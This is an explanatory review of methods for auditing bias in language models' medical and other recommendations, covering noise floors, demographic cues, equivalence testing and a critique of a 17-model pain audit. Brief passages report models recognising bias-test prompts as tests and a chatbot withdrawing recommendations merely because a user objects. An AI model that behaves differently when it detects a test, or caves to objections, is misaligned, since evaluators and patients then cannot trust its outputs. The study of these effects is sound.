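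The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation for patients labeled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that they also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. The same broad pattern appeared in the 2024 version, which had only synthetic cases, so the result doesn't seem to depend entirely on cases written by a model.

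Most of the differences in the 2024 version were small. For each model, the team calculated how far the groups' scores were from the control's on average, ignoring direction:

| Decision | Least biased model | Most biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Further tests | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Where to treat | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% | 25.0% |

Because this measure ignores direction, chance differences add up instead of canceling out, so the scores of 1% or 2% may be partly noise. The team did not repeat the prompts to check. The mental health results are too large to dismiss as noise. In the final version, according to TechTarget, the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. The pain study also found much larger differences in psychological judgments than in the choice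 of drug.

UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. A nearly identical figure in the 2024 version comes from a narrow test. The team challenged GPT-4o on 40 mental health recommendations that it had made for labeled patients but not for the control. GPT-4o had cited the patient's identity as a reason for 30 of them, and it withdrew 20 of those, or two-thirds. It withdrew only four of the other ten, in which it had not mentioned identity. A chatbot may also withdraw a recommendation simply because a user objects, and a busy doctor would have to notice the problem before objecting.

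## How random variation, names and question format affect a bias test

Anyone who tests a chatbot for bias has to decide how many times to run each prompt, how to indicate who the patient is, and whether to ask for a rating, a decision or a ranking. The pain studies made these choices differently, which may partly explain why their results differ. Several papers from 2026 measured how much such choices affect the result. Most concern other subjects, such as hiring or salary advice, but like the pain studies, they compare prompts that differ only in a person's identity.

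### How often answers change by chance

A common measure of bias is the flip rate, the share of counterfactual pairs in which the model's answer changes. Some of these flips would happen even if the prompts were identical, because a model's answers vary between runs. The noise floor is the share of answers that change when a researcher runs the same prompt again.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured random variation in a clinical agent, a model that works through a case in several steps. The agent judged how urgent the case was, ordered tests, received the results, decided whether to admit the patient, prescribed pain treatment and documented the visit. The researchers ran each of 16 invented cases ten times without changing anything and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. They then compared every pair of runs of the same case, which gave 4,320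 comparisons (45 pairs × 16 cases × 6 decisions). The decision differed in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

| Decision | Noise floor |
|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% |
| Give any opioid | 2.5% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% |
| Treat as highly urgent | 7.6% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% |
| Advise caution over controlled substances | 17.9% |

The last figure is high partly because the prompt gave no criteria for when caution was appropriate, so the agent may have interpreted the question differently from run to run. The opioid figure is low, but some of the 16 cases involved little pain, which made the decision easy. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so all of the random variation came from the other 21. A pain test built from borderline cases would therefore show more random variation.

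The noise floor also depends on the model. Across six models, it ranged from 1.3% to 11.1% for the opioid decision and from 2.5% to 23.7% for all six decisions together. Neither model size nor developer explained the ranking. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise floor on the model, cases and settings they are testing, rather than use a figure from another study.

Setting the temperature to 0 removed the noise in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and most of it in the fourth. A model they accessed over the internet still changed 2.3% of its decisions. A likely reason is that a company's servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests affects rounding in the calculations. Temperature 0 is also the wrong setting for testing a chatbot that runs at a higher one, because it can hide a shift in the probability of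 an answer, as it did with GPT-3 on Q-Pain, or make a tiny shift change the decision every time.

An early trial by the same team shows how easily random variation can be mistaken for bias. On four cases, changing the reference patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, altered 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the reference patient's own prompt altered 5 of 24. The repeated prompts were not fully identical, however, because the model had declined one of the reference prompts and the researchers had sent it again with extra wording.

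### Why the noise floor is not enough

It is tempting to conclude that a model is fair if its flip rate is no higher than its noise floor. This can be badly wrong. Suppose a model offers an opioid to the reference patient 50% of the time and to a second patient with the same case 30% of the time. If the runs are independent, the possible results are:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both patients get the opioid | 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% |
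| Only the reference patient gets it | 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% |
| Only the second patient gets it | 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% |
| Neither gets it | 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% |

The answers differ in 35% + 15% = 50% of pairs. But two runs of the reference patient's prompt also differ 50% of the time, since each answer is as likely to be "yes" as "no". So the flip rate equals the noise floor, even though the second patient is 20 percentage points less likely to get the drug.

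Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general formula for a yes-or-no decision:

> expected flip rate = average of the two patients' noise floors + (gap)²

The second patient's noise floor is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, so the two floors average 46%. Adding the squared gap, 0.2² or 4%, gives the 50% flip rate. Measuring the floor for both patients would therefore reveal that something is wrong, but a 20-point gap would raise the flip rate only four points above the average floor. A 10-point gap adds one point, and a 1.8-point gap, like GPT-3's in Q-Pain, adds about 0.03 points.

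The remedy is to count the flips in each direction separately. In the example, 35% of cases flip against the second patient and 15% flip in that patient's favor, and the difference is the 20-point gap. Flips caused by chance alone are equally likely to go either way, so they tend to cancel out. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, checks whether the split is more uneven than chance alone would be likely to produce. In 100 cases, we would expect about 35 flips against the second patient and 15 in favor. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

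Testing whether recommendations favor one group takes only one run per patient if there are enough separate cases. Random variation therefore doesn't undermine the Mount Sinai pain results, which compare groups' opioid rates over hundreds of cases. It is a bigger problem for measures that ignore which group a difference favors, like the one in the team's 2024 emergency study. For the published version of that study, the team re-ran 100 cases five times on nine models and found no significant difference between the repetitions. But as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, overall rates can stay the same while many individual decisions change.

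Signed differences can also hide bias, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, a model might undertreat Black patients with back pain and overtreat those with fractures. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this with 300 cases. When a change of identity raised the probability of a decision by 10 points in every case, the test detected it 94% of the time. When it raised the probability in half of the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test gave a significant result only 5% of the time, about the rate expected from false alarms. To find such opposing effects, researchers have to run both versions of each case many times. Small studies can miss consistent effects too. With 100 cases, the test detected the consistent 10-point shift only 44% of the time.

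Using the same random seed for both patients makes the flip rate hard to compare with the noise floor. Suppose one random number between 0 and 1 decides both answers in the example, and one patient gets the opioid if the number is below 0.5, the other if it is below 0.3. The answers then differ only when the number falls between 0.3 and 0.5, so the flip rate is 20%. The noise floor is still 50%, because it comes from runs with different seeds. A reader who compared the two would mistakenly think the model very fair. When Young and Matthews applied these checks to pain cases, they therefore also calculated a flip rate from pairs with different seeds.

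### Different cues, different conclusions

According to Young and Matthews, every earlier test of pain treatment stated the patient's race and sex outright. Q-Pain added first names but kept those labels. Labels make the patient's race and sex clear, but they may also trigger the careful behavior that companies train into their models. In practice, a chatbot may have only indirect cues, such as a name or writing style.

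*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of cue using 14.8 million prompts. In the prompts, imaginary users asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. The researchers signaled race with a label, a first name, a dialect, or a record of earlier conversations between a chatbot and a real person of that race. They signaled gender in the same ways, except for dialect. They tested Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and GPT-5.2.

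Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on three kinds of advice, for nine combinations. In eight of them, the model appeared to favor Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The results for gender also reversed in eight of the nine. The researchers then used the direction found with most cues as the reference. The result from a single cue would have differed from it 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, and many of the gaps were small, particularly for names. Still, a researcher who tested only one cue could not have known that another would reverse the finding.

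One explanation is that some cues hardly register as racial. Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts with a Black cue and asked them to infer the user's race. The models answered "Black" this often:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the list of names | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% |

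If a test with names finds no difference, the model may be treating Black and White patients alike, or it may not have connected the names with race. Asking the model to identify a patient's race is an imperfect way to tell, because a cue can affect its answers even if it doesn't state the race. For example, OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the advice of the other models.

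Names also signal social class as well as race, a problem that researchers have long recognized in résumé experiments. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of hiring, lending and triage decisions, warns that Hispanic names can suggest that someone is an immigrant. Because the popularity of names varies over time and from place to place, they can hint at age and region too. Age is rarely a problem in clinical vignettes, since most state it. Class is a greater concern, because mentioning a patient's income changed how often models recommended opioids in the Mount Sinai study.

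Using more than one name per group, as Young and Matthews later did with two, shows whether a result depends on one unusual name. But it does not separate race from class if all of a group's names suggest the same class. To separate them, researchers could choose names that people associate with different classes within each race, or state the patient's occupation in every version of the case.

### Dialect

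The best-known evidence that indirect cues can reveal a hidden bias comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now outdated. The models read posts in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or in standard English ("I am so happy..."), and then made judgments about the writer. No prompt mentioned race. The results were similar whether or not the posts in the two dialects were direct translations of each other.

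In one experiment, the post was the only evidence in an imaginary criminal trial. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison for 27.7% of the African American English users and 22.8% of the standard English users. When Hofmann and colleagues asked explicitly about African Americans, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all positive, such as "brilliant", but when the models were given only the dialect, they were all negative, such as "lazy". The researchers argue that training with human feedback had taught the models to avoid open racism but had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

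Newer models still show prejudice against Black dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether people seemed hireable. In all 19, Black names raised the share of "yes" answers, by 3 percentage points on average, while Black dialect lowered it by about 30 points. A test using only names would have shown a slight preference for Black applicants. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) also found that ten models linked Black dialects with more negative words about prospective tenants.

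The dialect gap is not purely a response to race, because dialect also changes how formal a text sounds. Formality plausibly matters in a job application but should matter much less in a report of pain. Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects and text full of errors, and found that a general bias against nonstandard English could not fully explain their results. None of these experiments involved painkillers, and the pain studies reveal little about dialect because their vignettes are mostly in a clinician's standard English. A patient who describes pain to a chatbot in dialect might get different advice than one whose doctor typed the summary.

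### Rating, ranking and place in the list

Most pain tests ask a model to assess one patient at a time, but a model that is fair in that format may not be fair when it compares several patients. In Martin Lukk's 2026 benchmark on charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when they rated requests one by one, but put some of them at a disadvantage when they ranked requests side by side.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications or patient descriptions that differed only in the name. The models rated each one from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked it in a group of four. The study planned 36 tests, one for each combination of area, format and comparison (Black, Hispanic and Asian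 names with White names, and women with men). None was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The reversal did not appear either. In hiring, the difference between the Black–White gap in ratings and the gap in rankings was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Candidates listed first in a ranking prompt gained 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of identity was 0.049, but the confidence interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero. Young and Matthews cite this study as evidence that the choice between rating and ranking had effects as large as those of identity, but the effect in question was that of list order. A researcher who uses rankings should therefore put each group in each place on the list equally often.

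The usual counterfactual pair also doesn't work when models are asked to rank applications. When the four applications were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them all equal every time. They also did so when only a hobby or neighborhood differed, so the ties are not specific to race. When asked afterward what the request was for, the models described 89% of these prompts as tests of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their results on a disguised version, in which the four applications differed in quality and each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. The models described only 2% of those prompts as bias tests.

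How much the null result rules out depends on the question format. For triage ratings, the estimate is very precise, with Black names scoring 0.003 points higher than White ones on the five-point scale (−0.015 to 0.021). For triage rankings, the study would usually have missed a shift of less than 0.23 places. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial bias to the rankings. When they added a shift of 0.50, their analysis measured 0.48, but it could not distinguish an added shift of 0.10 from zero. The triage results also rest on only 12 patient descriptions from *AgentFairBench*. Experts agreed on the right answer for 67% of its triage cases, compared with 88% of its hiring cases.

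Side-by-side comparison does seem to increase dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate posts in African American and standard English for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects was usually wider when the models saw both versions together than when they rated each alone. For DeepSeek-V3, the effect grew by about half. Naming the dialects in the side-by-side prompts widened the gap further in two of the models, so explicit labels don't always reduce bias. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, had found that naming the group brought out positive stereotypes.

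Researchers can also create a false bias by accident. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran an extra test with a reworded rating question, their schedule paired the White names with better applications, which had already scored higher under the original wording. Applications with White names averaged 3.43 and those with Black names 3.01, which looked like a strong effect of wording. The effect disappeared once they compared the names on the same applications.

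## The November 2026 audit of 17 models

On November 12, 2026, Young and Matthews published the widest test so far of bias in chatbots' pain-treatment recommendations. They collected 58,080 answers from 17 models, using six cases of their own and the 50 open cases from Q-Pain. Race and sex made almost no difference to the models' pain ratings, and the few clear differences within single models favored Black patients. No group was at a clear disadvantage in the opioid decisions either, but that evidence is less precise.

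### Models that copied the patient's pain score

In a pilot, four small models read six short cases in which patients rated their own pain, for example 9 out of 10 for a kidney stone. The models then rated the pain themselves. Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 repeated the patient's number every time, Gemma 3 did so in 83% of answers, and Ministral 3 in 61%. Three of the models gave the White man the same average rating as every other patient, and in the fourth the averages differed by at most 0.07 points.

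If a model copies its pain rating from a number in the case, a test will find equal ratings whether or not the model is biased. The pilot therefore makes it more likely that copying explains the near-identical pain ratings in the Mount Sinai study.

A model is not wrong to accept a patient's own pain score, but the pilot could not show how a model judges pain when no score is recorded.

For the main experiments, Young and Matthews replaced the score with a description of behavior, such as "pacing the room, unable to sit still, grimacing" for the patient with the kidney stone. This changed Gemma 3's treatment recommendations as well as its ratings. Gemma 3 recommended a strong opioid in 47% of answers when the case stated a score and in 29% when the case described behavior instead. The other three models' opioid rates hardly changed.

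### Cases, patients and models

The six cases are a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone, a sickle cell crisis, lower back pain, a migraine, and pain on the day after an appendix operation. Each has eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. One set of prompts states the patient's race and sex, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", while the other gives only a name and age, with two names for each combination. The models returned a pain rating from 0 to 10, a class of painkiller, and a one-sentence reason.

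Young and Matthews first ran these cases on the pilot's four small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A second study added larger open-weight models and three closed ones: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some models ran twice, with reasoning on and off or at high and low effort. Counting these settings separately gives 24 configurations.

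Fourteen of the 17 models, in a total of 17 configurations, also answered the Q-Pain cases, in which they had to decide whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high. Each configuration answered every version of every case three times.

The White man is the reference patient, and each of the other seven identities is compared with him separately. That makes 672 comparisons on the six new cases (24 configurations × 2 kinds of cue × 2 outcomes × 7 identities) and 714 on Q-Pain (17 × 2 × 3 × 7), or 1,386 in total.

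### Almost no differences by race or sex

Twenty-five of the 1,386 comparisons were statistically significant at the ordinary 5% level, but none remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the whole study. On Q-Pain, no group's average pain rating differed from the White man's by more than 0.17 points out of 10. By comparison, in the study by Hoffman and colleagues, medical trainees who held many false beliefs about race rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's.

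The gap in ratings between women and men had no consistent direction, whether the cases used labels or names. The Q-Pain cases still contained pronouns after the labels were removed, so only the six new cases test a name as the sole cue to sex.

Young and Matthews also applied a less demanding correction within each configuration. The Holm correction is a relative of Bonferroni that compares the smallest of seven *p*-values with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on. Six differences survived it, all on Q-Pain and all in prompts that stated the patient's race:

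| Model | Patient | Outcome | Difference from the White man (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Black man | Pain rating | +0.15 points (0.07 to 0.23) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | Pain rating | +0.15 points (0.06 to 0.23) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black man | Opioid offered | +10.3 percentage points (4.0 to 17.7) |
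| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black woman | Opioid offered | +10.0 percentage points (3.3 to 17.3) |
| gpt-oss 120B (OpenAI), low effort | Black woman | Pain rating | +0.16 points (0.07 to 0.25) |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | Black woman | Pain rating | +0.17 points (0.08 to 0.27) |

The six differences found on Q-Pain come from five sets of comparisons, which is about what chance alone could produce. Q-Pain has 102 sets of seven comparisons (17 configurations × 2 cues × 3 outcomes), and about five of those sets could contain a false alarm even if identity had no effect.

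All six favor Black patients, which is harder to attribute to chance, because false alarms should also involve Hispanic, Asian and White women's answers and go in both directions. When the prompts stated race, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients' on average, though the median gap was only 0.03 points. When the prompts used names instead, 12 of the 17 did. These counts are suggestive but not conclusive, because all of the models answered the same 50 cases and many learned from similar text.

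Young and Matthews rightly call a shift of a few hundredths of a point clinically negligible, but the gap in DeepSeek's opioid offers is not negligible if it is real. With reasoning on, DeepSeek offered an opioid to the White man in 84% of answers and to the Black man in about 94%. Every patient in these cases should get one, so a real gap would mean that DeepSeek left White men in pain more often. When the cases used names instead of labels, no group differed from the White man by more than five percentage points on this outcome, which suggests that the model was reacting to the word "Black".

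One possible reason is that companies train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. Young and Matthews did not test this, but it would also fit Zack and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 tended to agree that White men were exaggerating their pain. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) found in *Disparity Laundering* that race labels pushed five models toward more urgent care for Black patients in emergency triage. They consider this harmful, even though it appears generous, because care then depends on identity instead of need.

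Changing the patient altered an answer only slightly more often than repeating the same prompt with a new seed, by a median of half a percentage point. This is weak evidence of fairness by itself, because even a sizable gap in recommendations between patients adds little to the share of answers that change.

Young and Matthews used the same seed for both patients to try to reduce random variation. This worked well for most models without reasoning, but it made no difference in 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed, including every one tested on Q-Pain or the new cases with reasoning fully on or at high effort. A likely explanation is that a long chain of reasoning soon diverges once a single word differs, so the same random numbers then apply to different choices.

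### How an equivalence test works

None of these results shows that the groups receive the same treatment, because a test that finds no difference may have been too weak to detect one. Researchers often overlook this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, nearly always based on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the difference is too large to ignore until the researcher shows that it isn't. Pharmacologists developed the method to show, for example, that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends it for fairness audits because a model passes only on positive evidence that the gap is tolerable, so a company cannot pass by running a small test. The method also avoids failing a model over a trivial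 gap when the test is very large.

The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. Two one-sided tests follow, one to rule out a difference below the negative margin and one to rule out a difference above the positive margin. If each test uses the 5% threshold, this is the same as checking a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% outside at each end:

> −margin < lower end of the 90% interval, and upper end < margin

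DeepSeek's pain ratings for Black men, with reasoning off, were 0.15 points higher than for White men. The 90% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.21. It excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant, but it also lies far inside a margin of one point. A difference can therefore be real and too small to matter at the same time. All four combinations occur in the study:

| Result, with race and sex stated | Difference from the White man | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within the margin? |
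|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini's pain ratings for Hispanic women, Q-Pain | +0.05 points | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek's pain ratings for Black men, reasoning off, Q-Pain | +0.15 points | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek's opioid offers to Black men, reasoning on, Q-Pain | +10.3 percentage points | Yes | No |
| Gemma 3's strong opioids for Black women, six new cases | −10.0 percentage points | No | No |

Gemma 3's result on Black women is compatible with both no gap and a large one, so it does not support a conclusion either way.

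### How small is small enough?

Whether a difference counts as equivalent to zero depends on the margin. For pain ratings, Young and Matthews chose a margin of one point on the 10-point scale, half the two-point change that patients with chronic pain regard as important. All 574 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within that margin.

One point is a generous margin, as Young and Matthews acknowledge. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter scale as the smallest important difference for lower back pain. That equals 0.9 points out of 10, so by that standard one point is slightly more than a patient would notice. Both figures also come from patients comparing their own pain at different times. A model that rates one group half a point too low in every case could still do harm, but Hoffman and colleagues' half-point gap would pass as equivalent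 under a one-point margin.

This criticism is much weaker for Q-Pain, where the ratings also passed much stricter tests. All 238 differences were equivalent within half a point, and 237 within a quarter of a point. The smallest margin that covers every difference is 0.253 points on Q-Pain and 0.667 points on the six new cases.

Reporting the smallest margin that the data support lets readers apply their own standard. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, does the same so that the researchers' choice of margin cannot decide the result. This safeguard is useful here too because Lakens advises setting the margin in advance, but Young and Matthews added the equivalence tests to their first study after a review of the first draft.

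### Why the opioid results are less certain

The margin for opioid decisions was 10 percentage points. This is proportionally the same as one point out of 10, but much harder to stay within because each opioid decision is all or nothing.

If a model rates pain one point lower in one of the six new cases when the patient is a Black woman, its average rating over the six cases falls by only 0.17 points, well within the margin. If it withholds the opioid in that case, its average opioid rate falls by 17 percentage points, so one borderline patient can push the result outside the margin. In the first study, the confidence intervals for strong opioids extended as far as 25 points below the White man's rate and 20 points above it. No model in that study passed the equivalence test for all seven identities.

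With the 50 Q-Pain cases, one changed case moves the average by just two points, and the results are better:

| Margin | Opioid offers shown to be equivalent | High doses shown to be equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 229 of 238 | 222 of 238 |
| 5 points | 170 of 238 | 118 of 238 |

It takes a margin of about 16 points to cover every difference in either outcome.

A ten-point margin is also lenient for this question. A model that exactly reproduced the eight-point gap between White and Black patients in UCSF's emergency data could pass as equivalent, given enough cases. A five-point margin would exclude it, but Young and Matthews could not show equivalence within five points for more than a quarter of the offers and half of the high doses.

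The minimum detectable difference for opioid offers was 8.7 points or less in every configuration, and below eight points in all but one set of results, so the study would usually have detected a gap like the one in emergency departments. These figures are not corrected for testing seven identities, so the true limits are somewhat higher. Young and colleagues' earlier test of GPT-4 and Gemini could detect only differences of about 22 points or more.

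Young and Matthews think chat training has probably removed the most direct form of the bias that Logé and colleagues found in GPT-3 in 2021. That is plausible, but GPT-3's penalty for Black women was 1.8 percentage points in probability, and a shift of that size would be too small to detect in most of the newer models with the audit's three sampled answers per case.

Many models also had little room to differ between patients. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid in at least 95% of answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B offered one to every patient every time. Equivalence is easy to show when a model always offers an opioid, but it is weak evidence of equivalence in harder decisions.

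The largest gap in the same direction as the bias seen in human care was in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which offered opioids 6.7 percentage points less often to women with Black names than to men with White names. The gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (adjusted *p* = 0.22), and the model showed no such gap when the cases used labels instead of names. But with names, Young and Matthews could not establish equivalence for three of Gemini's seven differences in opioid offers, so it would be sensible to test the model again with more cases.

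### Why six cases can't produce a corrected finding

Repeated runs can't make up for a small number of cases. In the first study, each comparison with labels had 30 pairs of answers, but they came from six cases run five times each. If a model withholds opioids from Black women only when they have a migraine, all five runs of the migraine case will show it, but those five results are evidence about only one case.

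Researchers avoid this error by averaging all the answers to a case before testing for significance, so that the case is the unit of analysis. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly averages the scores for each entity the models were asked about, because with about two billion data points, almost any difference would otherwise be significant.

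With the case as the unit, the test works as follows. For each case, the researcher averages the difference between, say, the Black woman and the White man. If identity has no effect, each of these averages is as likely to be positive as negative. Six cases can have 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, patterns of plus and minus signs. The strongest possible evidence of bias is a difference in the same direction in all six. Two of the 64 patterns are that extreme (all plus and all minus), so the smallest possible *p*-value is:

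> 2/64 = 0.031

With six cases, the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/64, or 0.031. That is below 0.05, but there are seven identities to compare, and the Holm correction requires the smallest of the seven *p*-values to be below 0.05/7, or 0.0071. Six cases can't produce a *p*-value that low, however biased the model is and however many times it answers. Eight cases would just miss the threshold (2/256 = 0.0078), and nine would meet it (2/512 = 0.0039) if all nine pointed the same way.

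Young and Matthews acknowledge this limit and rely on Q-Pain for their conclusions. But it also changes the meaning of their headline figure, because 672 of the 1,386 comparisons were on the six new cases and had no realistic chance of surviving the study-wide correction. The informative result is that none of the 714 comparisons on Q-Pain survived it.

### Greg Baker

In the first study, Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's when the prompts used names. The largest difference was for Hispanic women, at 0.12 points (*p* = 0.015 before correction). Someone looking for bias might have reported these differences as bias against White men.

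Almost all of the apparent bias came from one of the two names given to White men. Greg Baker's average pain rating was 7.67, the lowest of all 16 names, while Todd Walsh's was 7.77, close to everyone else's. The other seven identities scored an average of 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker, and the other patient did not score lower in any pair. The same seven identities scored an average of 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh.

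Each average comes from 30 answers, so the gap between the two men amounts to three ratings being one point lower. The gap could be due to chance, and Young and Matthews did not test it formally. They offer it as a hypothesis about how a false finding could arise. If they had used only Greg Baker, as a study with one name per group might, they could not have found this gap.

All seven comparisons share the same reference patient, so an error in his results affects every one of them. If the recommendation rate for him happens to be low, the rates for everyone else appear high. Seven differences in the same direction may therefore have a single cause, rather than being seven separate confirmations. In the same study, Ministral 3 and Llama 3.2 recommended strong opioids less often for all seven other identities than for the men with White names. None of these differences was significant, and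 a few unusual answers about the reference patient would produce the same pattern as favoritism toward White men.

One odd name affects the Q-Pain results less because Young and Matthews used all ten of that dataset's first names for each group.

### Larger differences between models

The models differed much more from one another than any of them did between patients. For the White man in the Q-Pain cases, with labels, some of the results were:

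| Configuration | Opioid offered | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, local copy | 74% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 97% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 50% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 93% |

The Q-Pain expert's answer is always the low dose. DeepSeek without reasoning gave that answer 85% of the time, while Llama 3.2 gave it 5% of the time. A higher dose is not necessarily wrong, but a patient's dose would depend heavily on which model the hospital had chosen.

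Turning on reasoning also changed the answers. With reasoning on, DeepSeek rated pain almost 0.4 points higher but offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often. At high effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B also rated pain higher and offered opioids less often. This is another sign that a model's pain rating is a poor predictor of what it will prescribe. By contrast, Qwen3.6 35B rated pain about 0.4 points lower with reasoning on and recommended strong opioids around 30 percentage points less often, though this comes from only six cases.

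The same model can recommend different doses depending on how it runs. Young and Matthews tested two copies of Gemma 3 12B. One ran on their own computer with each parameter rounded to 4 bits, a common way to fit a model into less memory. The other ran on a company's servers at 16 bits. The two copies' pain ratings were nearly identical, but the 16-bit copy recommended the high dose for 31% of White men, compared with 6% for the 4-bit copy. Across all patients, the 16-bit copy's rate was higher by 25 percentage points with labels and 23 with names.

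Rounding is one possible cause. Another is the serving software, which differed between the two copies and may have wrapped the prompt in different templates. Whatever the cause, a hospital that reads about a model's safety may be running a version that behaves differently from the one tested.

Young and Matthews caution that these differences and the differences between patients are not measured on the same scale. On the dose question alone, however, both are in the same units. The largest gap between the White man and any other group was 9.7 percentage points, compared with about 25 between the two copies of Gemma and 87 between the most and least generous models.

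A model that gives everyone the high dose treats all groups alike, so large differences between models don't make any of them unfair or imply that a model's bias changes with its settings. The gaps between patients did not differ significantly between the two copies of Gemma, and only one gap changed clearly with reasoning. In prompts with names, DeepSeek rated Black men's pain 0.14 points above White men's with reasoning off, but slightly below it with reasoning on. Hispanic and Asian men's ratings fell relative to White men's by similar amounts, so the change may have come from White men's ratings rather than Black men's.

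### What the audit could have missed

Young and Matthews asked for a short answer in a fixed format in every prompt. This let them score 58,080 answers without human graders, but it left out much of what a chatbot would tell a doctor. For example, physicians in Akhras and colleagues' study found stereotyping in the advice GPT-4o added to its answer about a dying Hispanic patient, not in its decision to give opioids. Young and Matthews kept the models' one-sentence explanations but did not analyze them, so they could have missed such bias.

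The tests also used one wording, one temperature (0.7) and one role, a physician, with no further instructions. The cases are short and clear, and the clinical facts largely determined the answers. On Q-Pain, differences between cases explained 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings. In the first study, Llama 3.2 gave each case the same rating whoever the patient was. That is fair, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle an ambiguous patient.

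Q-Pain has enough cases to test for bias, but the right answer is always to give the opioid, so it can't show whether a model gives one group drugs that it should withhold. The six new cases include back pain and a migraine, for which a strong opioid is usually not the first choice, but six cases are too few to test for bias. A set of 50 or more cases that mixed both kinds of patient would solve both problems. Q-Pain has also been public since 2021, and a model that has memorized its answers might be less affected by the patient's race or gender.

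The audit was exploratory. Young and Matthews did not register their plans in advance, and they wrote the first study's hypotheses after seeing its results. They fixed the second study's models and sample sizes before data collection finished, but looked at interim results while testing the analysis. Between two of those interim runs, one corrected *p*-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 on the same data because the test relied on random sampling. They then increased the number of samples from 10,000 to 200,000. One of the six surviving differences, DeepSeek's opioid offers to Black women, has a corrected *p*-value of 0.047, so it could easily have missed the 0.05 threshold.

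These problems matter more for the six exceptions than for the main result, because researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data are more likely to report a false effect than to miss a real one. Vohra and Ravikiran treat equivalence bounds as the strongest support for their finding of no difference in other decisions.

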